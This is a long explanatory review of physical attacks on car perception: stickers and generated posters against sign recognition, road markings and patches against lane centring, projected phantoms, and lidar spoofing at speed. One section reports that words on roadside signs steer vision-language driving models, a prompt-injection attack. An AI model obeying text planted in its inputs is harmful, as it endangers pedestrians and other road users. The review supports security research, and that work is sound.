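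Wang's team chose the three published hiding attacks that had already carried over from one research model to another in physical tests. RP2 is a 2018 adaptation of the Eykholt group's method for detectors. SIB comes from the 2019 paper *Seeing isn't Believing*, and FTE from the 2022 paper *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original authors. On the research models, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of the published success rates, and the rebuilt SIB succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the original. Poor copies are therefore unlikely to explain the later results.

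These were black-box transfer attacks. The team designed each sticker pattern twice, once on YOLO v5 and once on Faster R-CNN, two public detectors that work in different ways. C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limits, and C2 both. The five pairings of car and sign, three attacks and two detectors gave 30 combinations, and the team tested each one in three drives.

The tests took place on sunny afternoons on the roof of an empty multi-storey car park. The car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove at 5 miles per hour, the car park's speed limit. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed limit sign as the car passed it, because that is when a driver would need the information. The tests therefore covered the whole sign-recognition system, but not what the car or its driver would have done next.

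Without stickers, all the cars recognised every sign. With stickers, two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 failed in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of the same attacks on unfamiliar research models.

The two successful attacks, RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB designed on YOLO v5, were both against C2's stop sign recognition. Both failed when the team swapped the two public detectors. No attack worked on C2's speed limit recognition. Choosing a method by its published success rate would have failed in this test. FTE had the best published record, with 89.8% on other research models and a success against one unnamed production car, but it failed against all four cars. RP2 had the worst published record, at 18.9%.

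The failure of attacks in 28 of 30 cases suggests that an outsider who copies one from the literature will usually fail. But on C2, two of the six attacks on the stop sign worked every time, so the overall success rate of 6.67% understates the risk to that car's owners. Wang and colleagues don't know why a commercial system did worse here than research models, but they suggest that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms or may still be using an older type of network.

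The team's estimate that the findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 is generous. It counts every car that five brands sold, but the team tested one model from each of four. Three runs are also too few to distinguish a success rate of zero from a fairly low one. All the failures occurred in bright, dry weather at walking-to-jogging speeds.

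### One good look is enough

Part of the gap between 51.6% and 6.67% may come from a design feature the researchers did not expect. They parked each car, held up a sign for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there. Ordinary tracking keeps an object in memory for about three seconds after it disappears, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation.

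For the driver this is a sensible feature, since a stop sign still applies when a lorry blocks the view of it. It also changes what an attacker has to achieve. Suppose that the car gets $n$ separate chances to detect a sign on its approach, and that the attack succeeds at each of them with probability $p$, independently of the others. A hiding attack has to succeed every time, because a single correct detection puts the sign into memory. An appearing attack has to succeed only once. The probabilities for the whole approach are therefore

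$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-p)^n .$$

With a success rate of $p = 0.5$ per frame and $n = 10$ frames per approach, an attack that hides a real object succeeds in about 0.1% of approaches, and one that makes a false object appear succeeds in about 99.9%. Counting frames instead of approaches would give 50% for both.

Since $p^n \le p \le 1-(1-p)^n$ for any $p$, memory never helps a hiding attack and never hurts an appearing one. How much it matters depends on how independent the chances are. In practice they are related, because the car sees the same sticker in the same light each time. If they all succeeded or failed together, either kind of attack would succeed with probability $p$. The all-or-nothing results on the rooftop are consistent with this. If a hiding attack faced ten independent chances per approach, $p$ would have to be about 0.977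 for it to have a 50% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The two attacks that worked on C2 must either have been nearly perfect at every distance or have succeeded for a reason that did not vary during the approach.

Wang and colleagues let $p$ vary with distance and derive $n$ from the car's movement. If the car can first make out the sign at distance $d$, drives at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to store a detection, it has $n = d/(vt)$ chances. With this formula they re-evaluated the three hiding attacks on the research models for which their inventors had designed them, using printed signs outdoors and assuming speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour:

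| Attack | Average share of frames in which the sign was hidden | Estimated success over the whole approach | Successful combinations on the four cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 0 of 10 |

Success rates fall for cars that remember signs because the attacks work poorly at particular distances. RP2 hid the sign in all frames between 25 and 30 metres but in only 10% of those between 5 and 10 metres, where a car that remembers signs would detect it. When the team tried the attacks on six other research models, they succeeded on average in 39.1% of frames but in only an estimated 12.6% of approaches. The 12.6% estimate is much closer to the 6.67% success rate on real cars than the published 51.6% is.

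But memory can't be the whole explanation. C1 kept a stop sign in memory for no more than 20 seconds after the sign left its view, yet all six attacks on C1 also failed.

The formula also suggests that the rooftop test was easier for the cars than a road would be. At 5 miles per hour a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres to a sign, and at 35 miles per hour about two. If the car gets one chance per second to detect the sign, a sticker that hides it nine times out of ten would keep it hidden throughout $0.9^{13} \approx 25\%$ of slow approaches and $0.9^{2} = 81\%$ of fast ones. These percentages are only illustrative, because real cameras deliver many frames a second and speed blurs both the sign and the attacker's pattern, but a faster car still has less time to detect a sign that is hidden most of the time.

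An attack like McAfee's, which turns one sign into another, falls between the two cases. If a car keeps its first reading of a sign, the attack has to work from far away. If newer readings replace older ones, the car uses the last speed limit it reads before passing the sign, so stickers that fail at close range, as the graffiti ones did in 2017, would achieve nothing. Wang and colleagues do not establish which rule production cars follow.

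### Posters that pass for signs

Hiding attacks have had most of the attention because a car that misses a stop sign may drive into crossing traffic. By the arithmetic above, making a sign appear should be much easier than hiding one. In the SIB paper, the hiding attack did better than the appearing attack when success was counted by frames. When the team applied the formula to both, the appearing attack succeeded in an estimated 64.2% of approaches on unfamiliar research models, and the hiding attack in 12.4%.

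It is hard to fool a car without people noticing. A plain copy of a stop sign would fool people as well as the car. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted to make a poster that people take for an advertisement or street art but a car detects as a sign. Two of the team, Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen, had also worked on the rooftop study.

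Their method, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image model, which starts from random noise and turns it step by step into a picture that matches a written description. The description keeps some features of a real sign but replaces the ones that people rely on most, such as the word "STOP", with something else. A sign detector then examines the picture. The search adjusts the starting noise to reduce a total error

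$$L = L_s + \lambda L_d .$$

$L_d$ is large when the detector's confidence in the chosen sign is low. $L_s$ is large when the picture matches the replacement features poorly, as measured by CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text. Without $L_s$, the search tends to return to pictures that resemble a real sign. In the team's survey, 68% of participants recognised the posters from an earlier text-to-image attack as the signs they imitated.

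Ma and colleagues filmed their printed posters outdoors, from up to 30 metres and from various angles, with a camera set up like those of Baidu's Apollo driving system. Averaged over all conditions, a detector recognised the false sign in 83.3% of frames. It recognised a false speed limit of 5 km/h in 97% to 99% of frames, by day and by night, and a false stop sign in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. They argue that a car with spatial memory would still register the stop sign on every approach at night, because it needs only one stretch of road where detection is reliable.

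The posters also worked on detectors they weren't designed for, where older attacks tend to fail. Ma's team pasted images from several attacks into 1,000 scenes and ran eight detectors on them. SIB's appearing attack scored 98.6% on the detector it was designed for and under 7% on six of the other seven. DiffSign averaged 82.7% over all eight, with a low of 42% on a detector called DETR.

The team then tested the posters on the sign recognition of two leading production car brands, using two types of sign in different positions, and reports a success rate of 97%, compared with 6.67% for hiding attacks. Spatial memory predicts a difference in this direction, but it can't be credited with the whole gap, because the newer attack also transfers better and the two studies tested different sets of cars. Still, this is the strongest evidence so far that an outsider who has never seen a car's software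 can put a false sign on the car's list of objects.

Whether the car acts on it is a further step. In the team's simulation of a complete driving system, the false stop sign caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, and the older attacks never did. A production car that merely displays the sign would leave the mistake to its driver. A car that obeys it might brake hard in fast traffic, with the risk of someone running into it from behind. The poster doesn't even have to stand where a sign would. It could be on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van, so inspecting the real signs would not find it. (Others have altered what cameras see on real signs with infrared laser light, which leaves nothing to find afterwards.)

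### Signs that give orders

All these attacks exploit a detector that matches visual patterns without interpreting what a sign means. Some newer research systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text, for part of the driving. Developers hope such a model will handle situations missing from its training data, because it can reason about what is in the image. But it can also read text in the image, so an attacker could try to mislead it with written words.

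In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model would treat words on a sign in the street as an instruction. One of their targets was DriveLM, a research system that shows a vision-language model pictures from six cameras around the car. DriveLM then asks the model a series of questions, such as which objects are important, where they will go and which actions could lead to a collision, and finally asks what the car should do. The attack adds a sign with a few readable words to the scene and leaves the questions unchanged.

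An arbitrary command often fails. In one example, the model detected pedestrians crossing and output a decision to stop, despite a sign telling it to proceed. The same word in different colours made it drive on. The researchers automated the search for commands that work. A language model proposes short commands, receives feedback on which ones the target followed, and builds a list of promising ones. An optimiser then tests combinations of wording and colours on a set of pictures and keeps those that most often produce the attacker's intended action. The attack needs only the target's answers, although the researchers also assume that the attacker knows the standing instructions the developers gave the model.

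With GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, the best signs made DriveLM choose the attacker's action in 81.8% of attempts. The rate was 81.9% on pictures not used in the search, compared with 2.1% without a sign. The signs had less effect on InternVL, a smaller open model that reads less well than GPT-4o. It chose the attacker's action in 51.3% of attempts on new pictures, but it gave the same wrong answers 33.1% of the time without a sign, so much of its apparent weakness to the attack was poor driving.

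The wording of the signs mattered more than their appearance. For signs telling the car to proceed, well-chosen words in plain black and white worked on GPT-4o in 66.2% of attempts, while poorly chosen words in optimised colours worked in 58.3%. Combining well-chosen words with optimised colours raised the success rate to 84.2%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so bystanders may not be able to read the instruction the car is following. A conventional patch of optimised pixels covering 5.5% of the picture succeeded only 10% of the time in a drone-landing task, though that test used a different vision-language model.

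For the driving results, the team digitally inserted the signs into still photographs of street scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and asked the model what to do. Because no car moved, a wrong answer in one picture did not affect the next, and the model had no chance to correct itself as the pedestrians came closer. The only closed-loop simulation was of a drone, which a sign diverted to an unsafe roof in 92% of landings.

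Burbano and colleagues placed a robot in the path of a small robot car with a camera. GPT-4o's output was a command to go ahead in 4.3% of pictures with no sign, 87.8% with a printed sign on the obstacle, and 92.5% with the sign standing to one side. The researchers scored these commands for pictures captured under various lighting conditions, and did not count collisions. The model's written reasoning included a warning that going forward might lead to a crash, but then cited the sign as evidence that the way was safe. The researchers did not test a production car, and the general-purpose models they used had no special training for driving or against such attacks.

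The 81.8% therefore doesn't measure the same thing as the 6.67% and the 97%. It applies to a design in which one model both reads the scene and chooses the action. A car that used such a model only for advice, and had separate software to avoid obstacles, might ignore the order.

Burbano and colleagues point out that making the model ignore text would be a poor solution, because road users do give legitimate instructions in writing. Automated cars already have trouble with road workers who direct traffic by hand or with signs. The Waymos that drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix made the opposite error to DriveLM's by giving too little weight to a real sign. A car has to determine whether an instruction fits the situation and comes from someone entitled to give it, but on a public street it has no list of authorized people to check against.

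## Can markings and projections on the road mislead driver assistance?

Researchers have used stickers and simulated road patches to make lane-centring systems leave their lane, and have made a Tesla brake for pictures of people and signs. A misread sign may only put the wrong symbol on the dashboard, but a false lane line can affect steering directly, because the system constantly finds the lines to the left and right in the camera picture and follows a path midway between them. Lane centring is a Level 2 function, so a human has to watch the road and correct its mistakes.

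### Stickers at an intersection

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Tesla Model S with software version 2018.6.1. The researchers had broken into the car's Autopilot computer and gained root access, which means full control of its operating system. They could replace the camera's image with their own just before it reached the neural network, then read the lane lines that the network returned. They couldn't work out how the network worked internally, so they treated it as a black box. But they could try one image after another on the same system they wanted to fool, which puts an attacker in a much stronger position than practising only on a public model. Attacking other cars with the same software would require no break-in, because the finished road markings work through the camera.

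The team first tried to stop the system from detecting a real lane line. In images from the car's camera, heavy changes on and around the left-hand line removed it from the network's output, but lighter changes had almost no effect. They then laid patches around a real line on the road, and the car's display showed only the line on the right. They thought a driver would find even this change, the smallest they made, hard to miss. They concluded that the lane recognition was robust against this kind of attack, probably because Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

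Creating a lane line took much less alteration. Three tiny squares added to a camera image were enough to make the network detect a lane line with high confidence. The team then put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection, where the real lines stop, and drove the car towards them with Autosteer, the steering function of Autopilot, switched on. The car detected the stickers as a continuation of the line on its right and followed them towards the wrong side of the road. Halfway across, it misidentified the line that should have been on its left as the one on its right and entered the oncoming lane.

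Tencent Keen Security Lab doesn't report how many times it ran the test, so the result shows that the attack can work but not how often. The lab attributed the failure as much to the car's steering decisions as to its vision. The car steered by the detected lines alone. If it had also checked where they led, it could have ignored a line that pointed into oncoming traffic.

### Why a good lane detector finds lines that aren't there

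The lane detector resisted the first attack and fell for the second, and Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Good to Be Safe*, trace its weakness to over-sensitivity. Road paint wears off, and dirt or other cars cover parts of it. A detector that reported only fresh, continuous lines would be useless on many roads, so it has to complete a line from fragments. Suppose, as a simplification, that it gives each stretch of road a score $s$ for how much it resembles a lane line, and reports a line if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. It can then make two kinds of error:

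$$P(\text{missed line}) = P(s < \tau \mid \text{line}), \qquad P(\text{false line}) = P(s \geq \tau \mid \text{no line}).$$

Lowering the detection threshold makes the network miss fewer worn lane markings but mistake more cracks and tar seams for paint. Better training can reduce both errors, but only for the kinds of marks that occur in the training data. An attacker can look for a mark that is not found on ordinary roads but that the network still scores highly as a lane marking.

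Jing's team, which included Keen researchers, automated the search for such marks. A list of numbers $x$ describes a mark's shape, position and brightness, and the search looks for the highest value of

$$S(x) = \frac{V_{\text{lane}}(x)}{V_{\text{perturb}}(x)}.$$

The score divides how strongly the false line shows up in the network's output by how much the mark brightens the camera picture, so a high score means that a faint mark produces a clear line. The team couldn't compute how each change would affect the network, so it compared five methods that require only testing candidate marks and observing the results. The best was particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidates step by step towards the best solutions found so far.

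For each of five recorded pictures, which differed in surroundings or lighting, the search found a mark that produced a false line. Scores were highest, about 579 and 563, on clean ground with nothing else in view, and lowest, 108, on dirty ground. Some marks brightened the picture so little that they were nearly invisible. The team couldn't control brightness that precisely on the road, so they used plain white stickers, which were small but easier to see than the digital marks. The car detected the false lines in bright and dark surroundings.

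In the final test, the car crossed an intersection in Autosteer mode at an average of more than 40 km/h, without human input. It followed the false line, ended up 5.1 metres to the side and kept driving in the oncoming lane. The test confirms Keen's result but isn't an independent repeat, because the car model, hardware and software version were the same and some of the researchers worked for Keen.

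Lane detectors also make such mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *LanEvil* (2024), a benchmark for lane detection, covers "environmental illusions", ordinary visual effects on the road that can lead to wrong decisions. Training on particularly hard examples improved robustness to lighting effects by 3.76%. Such illusions occur in normal traffic, so crash rates already include their effect.

### A patch that bends the lane

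Keen's stickers worked where there were no lane lines, but lane centring is meant for roads that have them. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) set out to mislead OpenPilot on properly marked roads. OpenPilot is an open-source Level 2 system that owners can add to more than 80 car models by mounting a dashcam-like device. Its code is public, so this was a white-box attack. They used the Dirty Road Patch, a printed sheet that looks like a stained repair to the asphalt.

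Fooling the camera once would achieve next to nothing, because the car limits how fast the steering wheel can turn. Even if one frame produces a wildly wrong steering decision, a car at 45 miles per hour moves sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrives. The patch has to work in frame after frame, and each success alters the next view. A car that has begun to turn left sees the patch from a new position and angle. For a patch $P$, the process is

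$$X_t = \mathrm{View}(P, S_t), \qquad \tau_t = \mathrm{ALC}(X_t, S_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = \mathrm{MM}(S_t, \tau_t).$$

Here $S_t$ is the car's position, heading and speed at frame $t$, and $X_t$ is the camera's view from there. The automated lane-centring system (ALC) turns this view into a steering angle $\tau_t$, and a simple motion model (MM) calculates where the car will be at the next frame.

The search takes thousands of rounds, far too many to drive on a real road, so the team simulated them from a single recording of the road without the patch. Their program converts each recorded frame into a view from above, adds the patch, shifts and rotates the scene to match the car's changed position, and converts it back into the driver's view.

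Improving the patch requires calculating how each part of it affects the steering, but some of the steering software doesn't allow that calculation. The researchers therefore targeted the planned path between the detected lane lines, which the software computes one step before the steering. In each round, the program calculates which changes to the patch would bend the path further to one side in each frame, averages them over all frames and applies the result. It allows only shades of grey darker than lane paint, and the real lane lines stay visible on the patch.

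The team tested the method on 40 ten-second clips of human driving in California, half on highways and half on local roads. They attacked each clip twice, with one patch to push the car left and another to push it right. An attack succeeded if the simulated car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the assumed reaction time of a driver. Between 97.5% and 100% of the 80 attacks succeeded, depending on how inconspicuous the patch had to be, and they took about 0.9 seconds on average.

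Patches succeeded far more often when their design took the car's own steering into account. With 36 metres of altered road, the Dirty Road Patch always succeeded, while patches optimised for a single frame succeeded in 50% of cases and false white lines in 54%. With 12 metres, the rates were 66%, 0% and 2.5%. False lines are thus a weak attack on a road that already has real ones. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also rates false lines as less effective than the patch, but describes the vulnerability to them as more severe because they are easier to put down.

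All these rates come from patches that the program added to recorded video. Sato and colleagues also ran three more realistic tests, each of which left something out. They first printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and pointed OpenPilot's camera at them. The system chose a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, compared with 23.4 degrees in the digital design, and the effect persisted under 12 lighting conditions. The camera stood on a tripod, so the test did not involve a moving car. They then used a 70-metre patch in a driving simulator, where a car running OpenPilot hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions.

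The third step used a real Toyota Camry, but no patch. The researchers fed the false lane positions from the simulation directly into OpenPilot as the car drove at 28 miles per hour along a dead-end road, past cardboard boxes just outside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten trials with the attack and in none of the ten without it. The lane departure warning never sounded, because it relied on the same lane detection. The collision warning came on in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the emergency braking never engaged. Cardboard reflects radar poorly, so a truck might have been easier to detect. Sato's team says it never drove a real car over a real patch, for safety reasons and because it lacked access to a test track.

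### Pictures of people and signs

A picture on a screen or a road surface can also cause false detections. Keen switched on the Tesla's windscreen wipers in dry conditions by showing a computed pattern on a television in front of the car. In their 2020 paper on advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS), *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues caused false detections with "phantoms", which are ordinary pictures of people, cars or signs shown by a projector or on a digital billboard.

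Researchers tested two driver assistance systems. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road and mistook a projected car for a real one. A Mobileye 630, which notifies the driver but doesn't steer or brake, displayed false notifications in response to road signs shown by a projector and on a billboard. According to The Engineer, the team also projected lane markings that guided Autopilot into the opposite lane.

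In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) describe the billboard attack in more detail. They placed a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road to stand in for a billboard, and played a McDonald's advertisement with a stop sign inserted for half a second. The Tesla, approaching with Autopilot on, detected the sign and stopped in the middle of the road. A person could easily overlook such a brief image, and someone who broke into a real billboard's computer could show one without going near the road.

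A phantom has no depth, and the Model X had radar and ultrasonic sensors that could have contradicted the camera. Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car treats an object as real even if only the camera detects it. There is a good reason for such a policy, since ignoring a real pedestrian is usually worse than braking for a false one. (Whether a second sensor or a longer memory for objects would stop such attacks depends on how a car combines them.)

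The team's proposed defence uses only the camera. Four small neural networks assess whether an object's light, surroundings, surface and apparent depth look real, and a further step combines their outputs. In the team's tests, it had a true positive rate of 99.4% and no false positives. In a car, such a filter would need to be extremely reliable, because its errors could make the car brake for a picture or fail to react to a person.

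Jing and colleagues object that the projections work only in the dark and that a driver can easily notice them. This objection applies less to an advertising screen, because drivers expect it to be lit and it may show the false sign only briefly. Neither method leaves anything at the scene for an investigator to find.

### Can the driver take over in time?

In replies that Tencent Keen Security Lab published, Tesla dismissed the sticker attack as "not a real-world concern", because "a driver can easily override Autopilot at any time" and should always be prepared to do so. The outside experts in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* thought that the demonstration highlighted safety concerns but fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on automated vehicles. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, publicly praised "solid work by Keen". The Register (2019)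 reported that Tesla had seemingly fixed the flaws, but the fixes in Tesla's replies concern the break-in that let the lab control the steering remotely. The replies describe no fix for the lane recognition and rely on the driver to override Autopilot.

The reply correctly describes how a Level 2 system is meant to work, but this safeguard works only if the driver notices the problem, realises that the car won't deal with it and corrects the steering in time. The markings themselves give little warning. When Sato's team surveyed 100 people about the Dirty Road Patch, fewer than 25% would have taken over before it took effect, even with the most visible version. For the two fainter versions, under 15% would have done so, about the same as for a clean patch. Ignoring what looks like a stain on the road is sensible, but it means that most drivers would react only once the car began to swerve.

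Jing and colleagues argue that this would be too late. They calculate that their car needed only 0.918 seconds to move 5.1 metres sideways, while drivers take 1.20 to 1.35 seconds to react to an unexpected event. The 0.918 seconds is not a measurement, and it is too short to be realistic. A car that starts out straight and accelerates sideways at a constant rate $a$ moves

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2} a t^2$$

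in time $t$. To cover 5.1 metres in 0.918 seconds, it would have to accelerate at 12.1 m/s², or more than 1.2 times gravity, which is beyond the grip of ordinary tyres. At 3 m/s², still a sharp swerve, it would take about 1.8 seconds. But after 1.35 seconds it would already be 2.7 metres off course, most of the width of a lane. An alert driver could probably stop the car from going the full 5.1 metres, though perhaps not from entering the oncoming lane.

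The times for the Dirty Road Patch are easier to believe. A car in the middle of its lane has to move only 0.735 metres to cross the line on a highway, and 0.285 metres on a narrower local road. Doing this in 0.9 seconds takes a sideways acceleration of about 1.8 m/s² on the highway and 0.7 m/s² on the local road, both well within a car's abilities. The average of 0.9 seconds is shorter than both the 2.5 seconds that Sato's team assumed and the 1.20 seconds at the lower end of Jing's range. A driver who reacts after two seconds may still avoid a crash if the next lane is empty, but might not have time if a truck is alongside.

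Neither team measured how quickly people take over. Both used reaction times for drivers in general, and someone supervising Autopilot could be slower because their attention has wandered, or faster because their hands are on the wheel and feel it turn. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks* (2023) did include interventions by human drivers and emergency braking when testing a related attack on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The paper stresses that both are important for preventing attacks. Drivers may be a better safeguard against this kind of attack than against a sudden swerve, because the gap to the car ahead usually closes more slowly than a car drifts over a lane line.

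When a phantom makes a car brake, the person who has to react may be the driver behind rather than the supervising driver. The supervising driver can press the accelerator once the Tesla starts to brake, but by then anyone following has to brake too. Tesla's reply doesn't cover the following driver, who hasn't agreed to supervise the system.

### Older versions and newer ones

None of these attack studies covers current software. Keen and Jing's team used a Tesla release from 2018. Sato's team used OpenPilot 0.7.0, released in December 2019, for its main results and the older 0.6.6 for the simulation. The Model X that stopped for phantoms had Tesla's hardware versions 2.5 and 3. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) reuses the Dirty Road Patch to test a defence.

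Tesla told Jing and colleagues that the stickers could change the car's behaviour and repeated that drivers must pay full attention, but didn't mention any plan for a fix. Later updates may have removed the weakness, since retraining a network changes which marks it detects as lines. An update probably helps less if the attacker can adapt to it. Sato's team tested its method on three OpenPilot lane detectors with very different designs. Patches succeeded in at least 90% of cases against the detector they were made for, and in 63% on average against another one. Switching detectors therefore weakened existing patches, but gave little protection against an attacker who had the new detector and could design a patch for it.

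## Can lidar, radar and cameras be fed false signals while a car is moving?

Researchers have hidden a pedestrian from the lidar on a car travelling at 60 km/h, but a human was driving. The same team also made a self-driving vehicle hit an obstacle, but at no more than 5 km/h. Unlike a sticker or road patch, which stays in place as the car approaches, a laser has to be kept aimed at a small, moving sensor. Until recently, nobody had managed this at more than walking pace.

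### How a false pulse becomes a point

If a lidar's pulse takes a time $\Delta t$ to return, the lidar registers a surface at the distance

$$d = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. The receiver reacts to any pulse of the right wavelength, including one from somebody else's laser. A false pulse therefore becomes a point at whatever distance its arrival time implies, and a delay of 10 nanoseconds moves that point 1.5 metres further away.

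The simplest attack is a relay, which records the lidar's pulse and sends it back. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey, describes an early experiment in which relayed signals made a lidar register two ghost walls. A relay can't create anything nearer than the attacker, who has to receive the lidar's pulse before sending the copy. From 50 metres ahead of a car, it could produce a wall at 60 metres but not at 10. To place a point closer, the attacker has to send the false pulse before the real one arrives, which requires predicting when the lidar will fire. This works only if the lidar scans in a regular pattern.

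False pulses can also hide real objects from the lidar. If a false pulse is stronger than the real echo, the lidar records the false distance instead. The attacker can choose a distance far behind the object, or one so short that the lidar discards the point as too close to be valid. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023) describes a version in which the false pulses reach the receiver first and obscure the obstacle.

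Flooding is a cruder attack, in which the attacker sends so many pulses that several fall into almost every measurement and the points land at random distances. The attacker doesn't need to predict when the lidar will fire. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), the resulting points are close to random noise and don't contain enough information on their own to reconstruct the scene. The paper therefore proposes using the full light signal that the receiver picks up, before the lidar reduces it to points.

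### From ghost cars to missing ones

False lidar points create a false obstacle only if the detector reports one. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, created false points in a laboratory and fed them to the perception software of Baidu's Apollo. Their first attempts produced no obstacles. A real car seven metres ahead fills a much wider angle and returns many more points than their device could imitate. The team then arranged the points to exploit the detector and claimed a 75% success rate, according to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020).

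Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the detector. They used up to 200 false points to imitate a car five to eight metres ahead. Geometry helps to explain how so few can be enough. A lidar's beams spread out at fixed angles, so the number of points on an object falls with the square of its distance:

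$$N(d) \propto \frac{1}{d^2}.$$

A car that returns 2,500 lidar points at 7 metres returns only about 100 at 35 metres, and one half hidden behind a van returns fewer still. A detector has to recognise cars from these few points to react in time. An unobstructed car at 7 metres should return far more, but a detector that doesn't check for this may accept 200 false points there as a car. In Apollo's simulator, a false car just ahead made a fast-moving vehicle brake hard.

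Most of this work tried to add false obstacles. In *You Can't See Me* (2022), Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues removed real ones by replacing their echoes. The lidar they attacked moved at up to 5 km/h and was no more than 10 metres away. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes another team's test of an attack from one moving vehicle on another. Both vehicles drove at similar speeds, so the lidar hardly moved relative to the laser and the attackers could aim by hand.

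Newer lidars made the attackers' job harder. Some fire at slightly random times, which makes the next pulse unpredictable. Others send pulses in pairs, vary the gap between the two, and reject echoes with the wrong gap, a technique known as pulse fingerprinting. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another, but they also work against spoofing. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024) tested nine lidars of both generations, where earlier research had relied on a single older model. (Takami Sato also led the study of the Dirty Road Patch.)

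Random timing stopped the attacks that depend on predicting the lidar's pulses, but it did not stop flooding. Against pulse fingerprinting, flooding had a success rate of only 2.1%, so IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds* is too broad when it reports that newer lidars fail to prevent the removal of objects.

### Aiming at a car 110 metres away

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, investigated whether such attacks would work at normal road speeds. None of the eight earlier physical studies they list had achieved an attack from beyond 15 metres or targeted a vehicle controlled by driving software.

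The main difficulty was aiming, since a one-degree error misses the target by about 1.7 metres at 100 metres. Earlier teams had looked for the lidar's shape in ordinary camera pictures. In an indoor comparison, this method always worked at 5 metres and never at 10. But a lidar constantly sends out infrared light, so it shows up as a bright spot on an infrared camera, by day or night. With such a camera, the team located three different lidars in at least 90% of attempts at up to 20 metres.

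A neural network distinguished the lidar from other bright spots, such as sunlight reflected by a street lamp, and a motor kept the laser pointed at the lidar. When the researchers pushed a lidar on a cart towards the camera at about 8 km/h from 40 metres away, the tracker was on target in 95% of frames. Lidar makers can't remove this weakness, because a lidar has to send out light to measure anything.

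The device cost about $2,300 to build, and the team ran it with laboratory equipment that cost several times as much. The team assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height.

The researchers rented a private road for the driving tests. The device and a pedestrian each stood two metres from the lane, with the pedestrian 10 metres nearer to the approaching car. A human drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards them, four times at each of six speeds between 10 and 60 km/h. The attack started when the car was about 110 metres from the device, but the team measured success only over the last 70 metres before the pedestrian, once the car had reached its test speed. The published success rates therefore begin about 80 metres from the device.

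The team used ordinary flooding against a Livox Horizon, a newer lidar, and ran the manufacturer's detector on the recorded points. For the Hesai AT128, which has pulse fingerprinting, they developed an adaptive version of the attack. Such a lidar has to tolerate small errors in the gap between its two pulses, so some false pulses will match by chance, and sending more of them produces more matches. But the attacker's laser overheats and loses power if it fires too often. The adaptive attack therefore fires mostly while the lidar is scanning the object to be hidden, and lets the laser cool in between.

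These figures are how often the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h. The rates without an attack are 100% minus the published detection rates, which the paper does not break down by speed.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Horizon, attacked | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attacked | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
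| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The Horizon results are strong evidence that the attack works at speed. Between 10 and 60 metres, the detector almost always found the pedestrian without an attack, and seldom did with one. The attack was not noticeably less effective at higher speeds. The study gives 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. If a car travelling at that speed first detects someone in its path at 20 metres and takes half a second to start braking, it will still be doing about 39 km/h when it reaches them.

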